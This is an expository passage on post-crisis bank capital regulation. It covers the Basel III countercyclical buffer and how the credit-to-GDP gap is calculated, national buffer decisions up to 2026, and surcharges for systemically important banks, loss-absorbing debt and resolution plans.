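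Brunnermeier and colleagues designed their version around that weakness. They argued that supervisors had plenty of discretion before the crisis but could hardly use it while lenders, borrowers and politicians were all enjoying the boom. They therefore wanted something close to a formula. Regulators and central bankers would first agree how fast bank lending could grow without outrunning the economy's long-run growth. They would then multiply each bank's normal capital requirement by a number that rose the further credit growth exceeded that rate. With a normal requirement of 8% and a multiplier of 1.25, a bank would need 10%. When the boom ended, the multiplier would return to 1, and the bank could use the extra 2 percentage points to absorb losses.

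They criticized Basel II's risk-based requirement but kept it as the base for the multiplier. It was still useful for comparing banks, and they thought banks would find two interlocking rules harder to game than one.

The Financial Services Authority suggested a buffer of about 2–3% of risk-weighted assets at the peak of the cycle, and gave the example of a minimum core capital ratio that rises from 4% to 7%. It preferred to set the buffer largely by formula, because a formula is not open to lobbying, but would have let regulators add more. Turner also noted that if investors read a falling capital ratio as a sign of trouble, a bank may not dare to use its buffer even when the regulator allows it. One alternative was to keep the buffer in a separate reserve, outside the capital ratio, as Spain did with its dynamic provisions. The de Larosière Group also favoured provisions of this kind, a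 recommendation that the commentary *De Larosière* (2018) welcomed.

In April 2009 the Financial Stability Forum published a report on procyclicality that asked the Basel Committee to make banks build up capital in good times that they could draw on in bad ones. The Bank of England's paper that November went into more detail. It considered capital surcharges on all lending and on particular kinds, such as commercial property loans, in case only one part of the market was overheating. The paper described preventing asset price bubbles as too ambitious and proposed aiming instead to keep banks lending steadily. It also questioned whether a fixed rule could cope with every boom.

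The Basel Committee settled the matter in December 2010 with Basel III, which lets each country's authority require a buffer of up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. The authority uses the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide but makes the decision itself. The buffer's size is close to what Turner had suggested, but the Committee dropped the near-automatic formula of the Geneva Report. One reason was that economists at the BIS had tested many indicators and found that the gap was good at signalling a dangerous boom but too slow to show when a bust had begun, so someone would have to decide when to release the buffer. Officials therefore control the buffer under the same pressures that Brunnermeier and his colleagues had wanted to remove.

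### Proposals that did not survive

Turner's plan also covered published accounts. Higher capital requirements in a boom would not reduce the large profits that banks report in good years, which raise bonuses and convince managers to expand. The Financial Services Authority proposed an Economic Cycle Reserve, into which banks would put part of each good year's profit. They would report their profit both before and after the transfer, and base bonuses on the lower figure. Accounting bodies never adopted the reserve. Besides the objections that accountants had raised in Spain, some feared that managers would use such reserves to hide their mistakes. Accounting bodies eventually agreed that banks should record losses earlier. The American rule of 2016 covers expected losses over the whole life of a loan, much as the Group of Thirty had recommended, but it does not make banks save in good years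 for an average bad one.

Charges tied to a bank's measured contribution to systemic risk fared little better. The Geneva Report proposed that supervisors adjust each important bank's requirement by a coefficient for the danger it posed to others. The Basel Committee used a score instead, and explained in 2011 that a set of simple indicators was more robust than the available models. That judgment was fair, since measures such as SRISK tend to rise late. The score is closer to the Group of Thirty's checklist of size, leverage, links to other firms and essential services such as payments and custody, all of which it includes in some form except leverage. The Geneva Report also recommended that supervisors keep the list of important firms secret, presumably so that creditors would not take it as a list of firms that governments would rescue, but the FSB has published its list since 2011.

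Brunnermeier and colleagues also suggested a second multiplier, for banks that fund hard-to-sell assets with short-term debt. They thought Northern Rock might have survived with exactly the same mortgages if it had borrowed for longer. Under their scheme a bank could still borrow overnight, but every extra pound of overnight debt would raise its capital requirement and so cost it money. Basel III instead sets minimum liquidity ratios, which follow the Group of Thirty's recommendation that banks have a cushion of liquid assets and a good share of long-term funding. The Basel Committee could also build on the liquidity principles it had published in 2008. The ratios address runs more directly than extra capital does, but they give a bank just above the minimum little reason to make itself safer.

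A related proposal, mark-to-funding, disappeared altogether. It would have let banks supplement current market values with valuations that reflected how long their funding allowed them to hold an asset. This could have reduced forced selling in a panic. But it would also have let two banks report different values for the same bond, at a time when few investors trusted bank valuations.

Anil Kashyap, Raghuram Rajan and Jeremy Stein presented the most unusual idea, capital insurance, at the Jackson Hole conference in August 2008. A bank would pay a yearly premium to an insurer such as a pension fund or a foreign government's investment fund. If losses across the banking system passed a set level, the insurer would pay the bank a large sum, giving it new capital when shareholders were least willing to provide it. To remove any doubt that it could pay, the insurer would put the whole sum in safe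 assets at the start.

Three weeks later the US government rescued AIG, which had sold promises to pay in a crisis without setting the money aside. The proposal addressed that problem, but it needed investors willing to tie up very large sums against a rare disaster, and no such market existed. The Squam Lake group preferred long-term debt that would turn into equity if regulators declared a systemic crisis and the bank's capital had fallen too low. Banks later issued many bonds that convert to equity or lose their value when capital runs short. But the Basel Committee accepted only common equity for the surcharge on the most important banks, since common equity absorbs losses without any trigger.

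Some proposals for changing the structure of banking were taken up in one country but not in another. Bright Law's *Fixing the banks* lists a Group of Thirty recommendation to restrict large banks' riskier trading on their own account. Paul Volcker, a former Federal Reserve chairman who led the project, presented the group's report to a Senate committee in February 2009 (Volcker 2009, *Statement of Paul A. Volcker*). Congress put a version of the restriction, the Volcker rule, into the Dodd-Frank Act. The UK's Financial Services Authority thought a complete legal separation between ordinary banking and market-making was not feasible.

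### Why governments adopted the ideas, and why only in part

The crisis explains why governments acted in 2009 better than it explains why they chose these measures. It made reform easier to agree. Basel II took five years to negotiate, from 1999 to 2004, whereas the Basel Committee agreed the main parts of Basel III in less than two. The G20 leaders helped by setting a deadline of the end of 2010. But a crisis helps anyone who has a proposal, including those who wanted to break up large banks or cap bankers' pay.

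The political scientist Andrew Baker attributes the choice to people who already held the ideas, whom he calls "norm entrepreneurs", meaning people who work to get a new standard of behavior accepted. In his account, Goodhart, Avinash Persaud and John Eatwell won Turner over in briefings in the summer of 2008, and Turner then made the case at the Financial Stability Forum. William White, who had retired from the BIS, advised German officials and briefed Canadian ones before G20 meetings. A Canadian and an Indian central banker led the G20 working group that endorsed macroprudential regulation in March 2009, and both countries had tried some of its tools before the crisis.

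Baker learned part of this in private conversations, which others cannot check, but the authorship of the reports supports him, since Goodhart and Persaud also helped write the Geneva Report. He adds that the older view, in which market prices reflect available information well, was of little use in late 2008. It had led officials to respond to the Asian crisis of the 1990s mainly by publishing more data, and it could not easily explain why the prices of so many assets collapsed together.

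Baker describes this as a rapid shift in ideas followed by "stunted" development in policy. Bank of England economists calculated that capital of 15–20% of risk-weighted assets would be best, but Basel III raised the common equity requirement only from 2% to 7%. Part of the reason is that the macroprudential argument calls for banks to build up capital in booms, which makes a deep slump the wrong time to demand much more of it, and Turner accepted lower figures for the time being. Advocates also disagreed about risk weights. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England wanted to rely less on complicated ones, while Mark Carney, who became chairman of the FSB, wanted to keep them alongside a leverage ratio. American, British and Swiss negotiators also pressed for higher capital than several EU countries would accept.

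Governments can most easily impose a principle on banks when the banks are in trouble, but that is also when governments are most afraid to set high requirements. In 2009, many banks were living on public money and were in no position to oppose capital requirements that rise in a boom. Two years later, the Institute of International Finance, which represents the largest banks, called using capital to steady the economy "unprecedented and untested". European officials resisted higher requirements because they feared that their ailing banks could not meet them.

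Matthias Thiemann, who studied central banks in the United States, Britain and the euro area, describes the reforms as "fragmented policy change", quick in some areas and slow or absent in others. He objects to treating them as either a revolution or a failure, whereas some scholars had called 2008 a "status quo crisis" that changed little. His evidence is 77 interviews with regulators and economists and a computer analysis of research on systemic risk since 1995. In his account, an idea has to convince economists, suit the habits of the officials who will apply it, and find political support.

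In 2009 the idea that finance generates its own cycles did not yet meet the first of these tests, because few academics had studied it. Regulators could agree on higher capital requirements for the most important banks, but proposals to restrain the cycle, especially outside banking, mostly became research projects or were left to national authorities. Central bank economists then spent about a decade building indicators that could justify acting against a boom, while their superiors worried that openly restraining credit would draw them into politics.

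Thiemann's account explains well why a fixed surcharge was easier to agree on than a charge that moves with the cycle. It explains the countercyclical buffer less well, since the buffer entered Basel III in 2010, before most of that research existed. Baker's account of well-placed insiders explains the buffer better. These insiders got it into the international standard, but they could not supply the evidence a national authority would need to decide when to switch it on.

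## Procyclicality and the countercyclical capital buffer

Procyclicality is the tendency of finance and financial regulation to amplify booms and busts. When house prices rise, borrowers look safer and banks lend more, which pushes prices up further. When prices fall, banks lend less, which deepens the fall. Capital rules can make this worse, as critics of Basel II warned in 2001. The countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB), which regulators raise in a credit boom and cut in a downturn, is meant to dampen these swings.

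### Risk weights that follow the cycle

Basel II let large banks calculate risk weights from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. If the estimate for a typical company loan rises from 1% to 2%, the Basel II formula raises the loan's risk weight by about a quarter. Suppose this happens to the example bank's 40 of company loans. Its risk-weighted assets rise from 65 to 75 and its capital ratio drops from 7.7% to 6.7%, even though nobody has defaulted. To get back to 7.7%, the bank must raise almost 0.8 of new equity or cut its company lending by a fifth, from 40 to 32. In a boom the estimates fall, and the same equity supports more lending.

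How far the risk weights swing depends on how banks make their estimates. A point-in-time estimate reflects current conditions, so it jumps in a recession. A through-the-cycle estimate averages over good and bad years, so it moves less. In *The open-endedness of macroprudential policy* (2019), which draws on confidential interviews with policymakers and bankers, the political economist Bart Stellinga reports that most banks leaned towards point-in-time estimates because these were easier to produce and suited their internal operations. After the crisis, regulators considered requiring through-the-cycle estimates but held back, because a long average can hide real losses and because banks that all use one prescribed model would make the same mistakes. Banks therefore kept much of their discretion over risk weights, and the Basel Committee added an adjustable capital requirement on top.

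### From credit data to a capital requirement

The calculation in the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) starts with the ratio of credit to national income:

ratio = (credit to households and non-financial companies ÷ GDP) × 100

Credit here includes bonds and loans from nonbank lenders, because banks suffer in a bust even when others did much of the lending. It excludes government debt, which tends to rise in recessions and would make the signal less clear.

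A high ratio is not alarming in itself, since credit tends to grow faster than income as a financial system develops. The Committee therefore compares the ratio with its long-term trend, which it estimates with a Hodrick-Prescott filter. This is a standard statistical method that fits a smooth line by minimising

sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²

A line that follows the data closely keeps the first sum small, and a nearly straight line keeps the second small. The number λ sets the balance between them. Economists usually set it at 1,600 to study business cycles in quarterly data. Credit cycles last longer, so the Committee chose 400,000, which produces a much straighter line. The filter is also one-sided, meaning the trend for each quarter depends only on data up to that quarter.

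The credit-to-GDP gap is the ratio minus the trend, in percentage points. It translates into a suggested buffer, as a share of risk-weighted assets, as follows:

- If the gap is 2 or less, the buffer is 0.
- If the gap is between 2 and 10, the buffer is 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8.
- If the gap is 10 or more, the buffer is 2.5%.

Suppose a country's credit-to-GDP ratio is 150% and its trend is 144%. The gap is 6 percentage points, halfway between the thresholds of 2 and 10, so the suggested buffer is 1.25%. A bank with 400 billion of risk-weighted assets, all from lending in that country, would need another 5 billion of capital. Each further point on the gap would add 1.25 billion, up to a total of 10 billion.

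Banks meet the buffer with common equity, on top of the 7% that Basel III already requires. A bank that falls short can keep operating but faces limits on dividends and bonuses. Authorities announce an increase up to 12 months ahead to give banks time to build the capital, but a cut takes effect at once.

Because many banks lend abroad, countries also apply one another's buffers, which is known as reciprocity. A bank with 60% of its relevant lending in a country with a 1% buffer, 30% in one with a 2% buffer and 10% in one with none would face a buffer of 1.2%, the weighted average. Its home supervisor may set a higher rate on the foreign lending but not a lower one. Without reciprocity, foreign banks could undercut the local banks subject to the buffer. Reciprocity does not cover non-bank lenders. Their loans count towards the gap, but they do not have to meet the buffer, so they can take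 over some of the lending it discourages.

### Why the formula is only a guide

The Committee tells authorities to calculate and publish the suggested buffer but leaves the decision to them, a compromise that officials call guided discretion. Authorities may give more weight to house prices, borrowing costs or surveys of lenders, as long as they explain their choice. Many policymakers would have preferred a rule, for the reasons in the Geneva Report. But the Committee had already concluded that a strict rule would need an indicator that never sent false signals. Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina, in their chapter of *Crisis Aftermath*, quote its judgment that "this level of confidence will not be possible."

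The case for the gap rests mainly on work by Mathias Drehmann, Claudio Borio and colleagues at the BIS and the Bank of Spain, who compared it with other indicators across dozens of countries. The gap tended to rise smoothly, and well above trend, before the most serious banking crises. House and share prices also rose beforehand, but they usually fell back long before banks got into trouble, so a buffer tied to them would have been released too early. Bank profits gave good warning in Britain and the United States before 2008 and in Spain around 1990, but did poorly elsewhere. Low loan losses were little help because losses are low in every expansion, whether or not it is dangerous. The interest premium on corporate bonds worked well around 2008, but in earlier American data it indicated more stress during the mild recession of 2001 than during the banking troubles of around 1990.

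Critics raised two main objections to the gap, one of which is that regulators cannot measure it reliably in real time. If a few more years of data moved the trend in the example from 144% to 148%, the gap would shrink to 2 and the buffer to zero. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, economists at the Federal Reserve, compared the American gap as officials would have calculated it at the time with the gap calculated later from the full series. The revisions were as large as the gap itself. They arose mainly because officials using the filter cannot tell whether the latest rise in credit is a temporary boom or the start of a new trend. Corrections to the statistics explained little of the difference. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated that a regulator who relied on the early figures might have needlessly curtailed a large volume of lending, although interest rates on loans would have risen only modestly.

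The BIS replies that the trend calculated with later data may describe history better, but officials can't use it when they have to make a decision. It judges the gap by whether it gives useful warnings with the data available at the time, which is why its economists had tested the one-sided version. In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis accepted that many criticisms had merit but called the gap "a robust single indicator" across a large set of countries and crises. This is a good answer to the claim that the gap is useless, but it is less help to an official deciding about one country in one year, because an indicator that does well on average can still give that country a false alarm.

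Repullo and Saurina raised the other main objection, that the buffer could rise at the wrong time. In most of the countries they studied, the gap tended to move in the opposite direction to economic growth, because a fall in GDP pushes up the credit-to-GDP ratio. If credit is 150 and GDP is 100, and GDP then falls by 4 while credit stays the same, the ratio rises from 150% to 156%. With little change in the trend, the formula could add almost 2 percentage points to the buffer in the middle of a recession. Repullo and Saurina suggested using credit growth as the guide instead, and Gonzalez, Marinho and Lima (2017), in *Re-anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, later proposed growth in the credit-to-GDP ratio.

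The Committee had partly anticipated this objection. In its guidance, it warns against following the gap when it has risen only because GDP has fallen, and it prefers the gap to credit growth because growth rates vary widely from quarter to quarter. Defenders of the gap add that the buffer is meant for credit cycles, which are longer and rarer than recessions. This reply holds if officials use judgment, but it implies that applying the formula mechanically would be unsafe.

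The gap is also misleading after a big boom, because the trend absorbs the boom. When credit then shrinks, the gap turns deeply negative and can stay there through the start of the next boom. An EU official told Stellinga that the gap stood at minus 25 in some countries and might take fifty years to recover. *Credit Cycles and the Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2018), a study from SEACEN, a research centre for Asian central banks, shows that the buffer a country would have had in the past also depends on its authority's choice of credit measure and filter.

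Stellinga argues that better statistics would not solve these problems, because endogenous risk comes from market participants' own reactions. One consequence, he argues, is that this risk is hard to measure. Market prices give little warning, as Crockett had observed, and past crises are an imperfect guide because each crisis tends to grow out of something new. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors systemic risk in the EU, planned to publish colour-coded risk maps but decided to keep them internal. An official told Stellinga that many of the indicators had turned green just when his colleagues were most worried.

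Regulators also become part of the system they are trying to steady. If they tie the buffer to one indicator, banks and investors will adapt to it until it no longer measures what it used to. If they rely on judgment, banks and investors can take a sudden cut in the buffer as an official announcement that a crisis has begun. The ESRB suggested avoiding this by making releases almost automatic, based on public market indicators, but that again requires finding an indicator that works. Policymakers therefore settled for rules that do not specify when to raise the buffer, by how much, or when to release it, which Stellinga calls open-endedness.

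Other scholars had blamed the modest reforms on lobbying by banks or on divisions among reformers. Stellinga objects that these explanations assume a workable policy was available. His account fits the buffer well, because the Committee and the European authorities gave much the same reasons in public when they rejected a strict rule. But officials have an interest in calling a task impossible rather than admitting that they gave way. Measurement uncertainty also does not explain why the usual ceiling is 2.5% rather than 5%, or why countries with similar information have used the buffer so differently.

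### A brake or a cushion?

A buffer that rises in a boom could slow lending when credit is growing too fast, by making loans more expensive. It could also give banks capital to absorb losses and keep lending in a bust. The Basel Committee made protecting banks and their lending in a bust the primary aim, and called the restraint on credit in a boom "a positive side benefit".

Switzerland provided an early test of whether the buffer could slow lending. In February 2013 its government activated a version that applied only to home loans, at 1% of the risk-weighted assets from residential mortgages. The direct cost to borrowers was bound to be small. A mortgage of 1 million francs with a risk weight of 35% counts as 350,000 francs of risk-weighted assets, so the buffer requires 3,500 francs of extra equity. If equity costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than debt, the requirement adds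 350 francs a year to the cost of the loan, or about 0.035 percentage points of interest.

Christoph Basten and Catherine Koch examined the effect with data from an online platform where several banks bid for the same household's mortgage, so they could compare how different banks priced an identical borrower before and after the change. Banks with little spare capital, and banks that specialised in mortgages, raised their rates more than their competitors did. Some lending therefore shifted towards stronger banks, which was useful, but the weaker ones did not become more reluctant to lend to risky households. Raphael Auer, Alexandra Matyunina and Steven Ongena found that, as a side effect, banks with more mortgages on their books lent more to businesses, especially small and risky ones, although those firms paid more for the credit. The government doubled the mortgage buffer to 2% in January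 2014, which suggests that it did not think 1% had cooled the market enough.

The best evidence on the cushion comes from Spain's dynamic provisions, which made banks build reserves against bad loans in good years. Gabriel Jiménez, Steven Ongena, José-Luis Peydró and Jesús Saurina matched individual loan records to the borrowing firms. Many Spanish firms borrow from more than one bank, and the rule affected some banks more than others, so the economists could compare how two banks treated the same firm at the same time. This comparison rules out the explanation that the better-protected bank had healthier customers.

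When Spain introduced the rule in 2000, the banks that had to set aside more cut their lending, but firms mostly replaced the money by borrowing from other banks. In the crisis after 2008, firms could not switch banks as easily. An extra percentage point of buffer at a firm's banks then meant 9 percentage points more credit for the firm, 6 points more employment and a 1-point higher chance of survival.

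These results give more support to using the buffer to absorb losses in downturns than to using it to restrain lending in booms. But all three studies compare banks with one another, so they do not show how much total lending would change if every bank in a country faced the same higher requirement. Spanish banks could also draw on their reserves without an official decision, whereas banks rely on an authority to release the Basel buffer. In 2020, many banks were reluctant to use the capital that regulators had freed or told them they could run down. Two of the Spanish study's four authors worked at the Bank of Spain, which had designed the rule, but the study's method leaves little room for this to have biased the results.

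### From zero to a neutral rate

The Committee expected countries to use the buffer rarely and keep it at zero in ordinary times. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which sets the UK rate, moved away from this early. In April 2016 it said it would aim for a rate of about 1% when risks were neither high nor low, and in December 2019 it raised that figure to about 2%, according to a note added to the Bank of England's *The Financial Policy Committee's approach to setting the countercyclical capital buffer* (2016). The table shows the decisions that changed the UK rate.

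| Decision | UK rate | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 0.5% | Never: the FPC reversed it in July 2016, after the Brexit referendum |
| June 2017 | 0.5% | June 2018 |
| November 2017 | 1% | November 2018 |
| December 2019 | 2% | Never: the pandemic came first |
| March 2020 | 0% | Immediately |
| December 2021 | 1% | December 2022 |
| July 2022 | 2% | July 2023 |

Two of the six increases never took effect, because the referendum result and later the pandemic came during the year that banks had to prepare. When the pandemic began, the FPC had 1% to release instead of the 2% it had announced three months earlier. Neither shock followed from a British credit boom, so even a perfect measure of the credit gap would not have helped the FPC anticipate either one.

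The Federal Reserve has never raised the countercyclical capital buffer above zero. Under its policy, the buffer applies only to large banks and takes effect when risks are meaningfully above normal. In March 2019 its board voted 4–1 to keep the rate at zero, with Lael Brainard dissenting. Supporters of that decision point out that large American banks already face surcharges and demanding stress tests, but the Federal Reserve cannot lift those requirements as quickly as it could release a buffer. The unchanged rate might also reflect inaction bias, the tendency to put off measures whose drawbacks are immediate and visible, although the rate alone does not prove it.

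Many other authorities concluded from the pandemic that they needed a buffer they could release, because a country whose buffer stood at zero in early 2020 could not cut it. Behn, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *A positive neutral rate for the countercyclical capital buffer*, drew on that experience to argue that euro-area countries should keep the rate above zero in normal times. The Basel Committee had endorsed the practice in 2022 as a voluntary option. Ireland's central bank treats 1.5% as the neutral rate and has applied it since June 2024, as Zawya's *Irish central bank increases capital buffer for banks to 1.5%* reported.

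With a positive neutral rate, the policy depends less on spotting a boom in time. Officials still have to decide when to release the buffer and when to rebuild it, and a buffer that is nearly always on is in effect a higher permanent requirement that officials can suspend. Whether that makes credit more expensive depends partly on how much spare capital banks would have kept anyway. The Bank of England's *FPC review of UK bank capital* summarises a 2026 meeting at which participants noted that British banks keep less capital above their requirements than banks in countries with lower neutral rates. One interpretation is that investors expect British banks to be able to use about 1.2 percentage points more of their required buffers in a crisis than other European banks.

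Some authorities do adjust the rate as credit conditions change. The Czech National Bank cut its rate from 2.25% to 2% in 2023, after new lending for house purchases fell by about 27% in a year, according to MNI's *Bank Board Releases Details Of Decision On CCyB Rate Adjustment*. The current Basel guidance, on the BIS website, also provides for buffers on a single type of lending, like Switzerland's.

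The UK rate was still at its neutral setting of 2% on 26 November 2026, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). That day, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned of a greater risk that several weaknesses would hit at once, including high government debt, leveraged hedge funds and the complex financing of AI investment. These risks lie largely outside the household and company borrowing that the credit gap measures. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) records that in July the FPC judged British household and company debt to be low by historical standards, and kept the buffer at 2% so that banks could absorb unexpected shocks without cutting their lending.

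A neutral rate of 2% leaves room to raise the buffer by only half a percentage point before it reaches the usual 2.5% maximum. David Aikman, a former Bank of England economist, told MNI that he would prefer a range of 0–5%, and his modelling with other central bank economists suggests that authorities have used the buffer too cautiously. A country may already set a rate above 2.5% for its own banks, but other countries do not have to apply the excess to their own banks' lending there, so foreign banks could keep lending on easier terms.

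## Systemic importance: bank surcharges and the designation of other firms

Surcharges for systemically important banks depend on how much damage a bank's failure would do, whereas the countercyclical buffer adds the same percentage for every bank lending in a country. The idea that some banks matter more than others is much older. In 1984 American regulators rescued Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, indicated to Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest fail, and a congressman at the hearing called such a bank "too big to fail". The Comptroller considered only size, and the banks he protected took on no extra duties in return.

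### From "too big to fail" to a score

Size matters because other banks cannot quickly replace a very large volume of lending. But when Washington Mutual, the largest insured bank ever to fail in the United States, collapsed ten days after Lehman Brothers, JPMorgan took over its branches and deposits overnight. Other features can make a failure worse than the firm's size suggests. One is interconnectedness, which made AIG dangerous because so many banks relied on its promises. Another is a lack of substitutes. Bank of New York Mellon looks after securities for investors around the world, who could not move them elsewhere in a weekend. A third is complexity. Lehman's complexity, including its hundreds of thousands of derivative contracts, kept its administrators busy for years.

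The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks* scores these four features and adds cross-border activity, because a bank spread over many countries is harder to wind down. Each of the five categories makes up 20% of the score.

| Category | What the score counts |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, as in the leverage ratio |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country |
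| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, and securities outstanding |
| Substitutability | Assets in custody, payments, underwriting and trading volume |
| Complexity | Derivatives traded off exchanges, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale |

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks, which includes the world's 75 largest:

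indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ sample total) × 10,000

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's scoring method combines the indicators within each category and then averages the five categories. A bank with 3% of the sample total in every category scores 300 in each, so its overall score is also 300. For size, 3% was about €3.4 trillion of exposures at the end of 2024. A bank that scores at least 130 is a global systemically important bank (G-SIB), and its surcharge depends on its score range, or bucket. According to the Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a score of 300 falls in the bucket from 230 to 329, which carries a surcharge of 1.5% of risk-weighted assets. If the bank has €1 trillion of these assets, it needs €15 billion more common equity.

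The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026. It contains 29 banks, which Portfolio (2026) lists by bucket.

| Score range | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Goldman Sachs, Crédit Agricole, UBS |
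| 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, Deutsche Bank, BPCE, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

Only two banks changed buckets from the 2025 list. BNP Paribas moved up and MUFG moved down. BNP Paribas has until January 2028 to meet the higher surcharge, and Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026) reports that its common equity was already 12.91% of risk-weighted assets in September. The move would also raise its required leverage ratio from 3.85% to 4.10%, if its other requirements stay the same. The Committee started with an empty top bucket to discourage the largest banks from growing into it, and will add another bucket above it if a bank does.

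A bank's score depends on more than its size. Santander scored 208 overall, with 178 for size but 493 for cross-border activity, according to OKDiario's *Banco Santander gana más peso en la banca mundial* (2026). The method can also understate a bank's importance. The Committee capped the substitutability category at 500 after finding that it affected scores more than intended. The cap benefits the banks whose services are hardest to replace. A custody bank that would have scored 1,200 in that category loses 140 points from its overall score, more than a whole bucket.

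The score measures the harm that a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Supervisors may override the score in exceptional cases, but only on evidence about that harm.

### The second American method

The international score measures banks relative to one another, so if every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives, no score would change. The Federal Reserve (2015) responded with a second method, which compares each American G-SIB with fixed amounts instead of its competitors' current totals. It also replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding, the kind of borrowing that Bear Stearns lost within days. Each bank must meet the higher of the two surcharges, which the Federal Reserve estimated in 2015 would range from 1% to 4.5%. With fixed amounts, however, inflation alone raises a bank's score, and in March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed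 adjusting the method for growth in nominal GDP.

The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* explains how much capital a given score should require. It aims to make the expected harm from a G-SIB's failure (the harm multiplied by the probability of failure) no greater than that from a large bank just outside the group. For example, if a G-SIB's failure would do three times as much harm and the smaller bank has a 0.6% chance of failing in a given year, the G-SIB should have enough capital to lower its own chance to 0.2%. This gives the surcharge a clear purpose, but the result depends on which smaller bank the Federal Reserve picks for comparison. The method also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the score, and there have been too few G-SIB failures to test this.

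### Loss-absorbing debt and living wills

A surcharge makes a bank's failure less likely, and two other requirements are meant to make it less damaging. The first, total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), requires G-SIBs to have capital and long-term debt that together equal at least 18% of risk-weighted assets, plus the usual capital buffers. If a bank fails, the authorities can write the debt down or convert it into shares. This is called a bail-in because the bank's creditors bear the loss instead of taxpayers.

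The example bank with 100 of assets had 65 of risk-weighted assets and 5 of equity. If it were a G-SIB, it would need 11.7 of loss-absorbing capacity, leaving aside the buffers, so it would replace 6.7 of its short-term borrowing with long-term bonds. If it then lost 6, its assets would be worth 94 against debts of 95. The authorities would turn all the bonds into shares, which would reduce the debts to 88.3 and give the bank 5.7 of new equity. The old shareholders would lose everything and the bondholders would own the bank, while depositors would still have all their money.

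New equity does not stop a run if lenders doubt the bank's accounts, so a bank in this position may still need a public lender. In October 2026 an FSB review found that fewer than half of the jurisdictions it examined had clearly defined emergency funding that was large enough and quick to mobilise. Portfolio's *Ezer sebből véreznek a bankválságkezelő mechanizmusok* (2026) reports that only Hong Kong, Japan, Britain and the United States fully met the standard. Those that fell well short included the EU's banking union and Switzerland, where the government had helped arrange the sale of Credit Suisse in 2023.

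The second requirement is a resolution plan, usually called a living will, in which the bank explains how authorities could wind it down without a panic. Among other things, the plan shows which subsidiaries owe money to one another and which services must keep running. Supervisors had lacked this kind of information about Lehman. American regulators can reject a plan and restrict the bank until it fixes the problems. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rejected the plans of five large banks, including JPMorgan and Bank of America. They also rejected Wells Fargo's revised plan, and barred the bank from setting up foreign banking units or buying nonbank subsidiaries until it fixed the plan.

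### What the surcharges changed

The Financial Stability Board (2021) evaluated reforms it had helped to create for systemically important banks and concluded that they had made banks more resilient and benefited society on balance. In the preface to the full report, the Board said the reforms had reduced moral hazard, meaning the temptation to take risks that others will pay for, "without material side-effects". It acknowledged that few banks had gone through resolution, so the evidence on that part of the reforms was indirect.

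If investors expect the government to rescue a bank, they lend to it more cheaply than its condition justifies. Economists can therefore look for indirect evidence of the reforms' effects in banks' borrowing costs and risk-taking without waiting for a failure, as CORE Econ's *Too big to fail* points out. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu found that large American banks paid noticeably more to borrow after Lehman's bankruptcy than before it, at the same estimated risk of insolvency. This suggests that creditors thought a rescue less likely. Creditors may have learned much of this from the bankruptcy itself, before any surcharge existed.

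Banks warned that surcharges would reduce lending. Giovanni Favara, Ivan Ivanov and Marcelo Rezende used American loan records to compare the same company's borrowing from different banks. G-SIBs facing higher surcharges lent less, but their customers borrowed more elsewhere, and the companies' total borrowing did not fall measurably. Markus Behn and Alexander Schramm studied large loans that several banks make together and found that banks on the G-SIB list shifted towards safer borrowers without cutting their overall volume. Both results are reassuring about the supply of credit, though some of the risk may have moved to other lenders.

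Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, criticised the draft of the FSB's evaluation for viewing equity too narrowly. The draft covered whether equity prevents bankruptcy and discourages risk-taking, but not whether well-capitalised banks have to sell fewer assets after a loss. In the earlier fire-sale example, doubling the bank's equity cut its forced sales by more than half. An evaluation that omits this effect probably understates how much extra capital benefits the financial system.

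The best-documented side effect is window-dressing, in which banks shrink temporarily before their reporting date. Suppose a bank has a score of 232 and €500 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it lowers the score to 229, its surcharge falls from 1.5% to 1%, and it needs €2.5 billion less equity. It could do this by cancelling about €3.2 trillion of derivatives before the end of the year. That total is the contracts' face value, which is used to calculate payments and is what the score counts. Many contracts offset one another, so cancelling them in pairs may hardly change the bank's risk.

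Behn and three co-authors at the European Central Bank found that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at the end of the year, and that banks with more to gain from doing so reduce them more. Other firms still need some of these services, such as repo lending, in late December. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed basing the score on averages over the year, which would make a brief reduction much less useful.

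### Designating firms that are not banks

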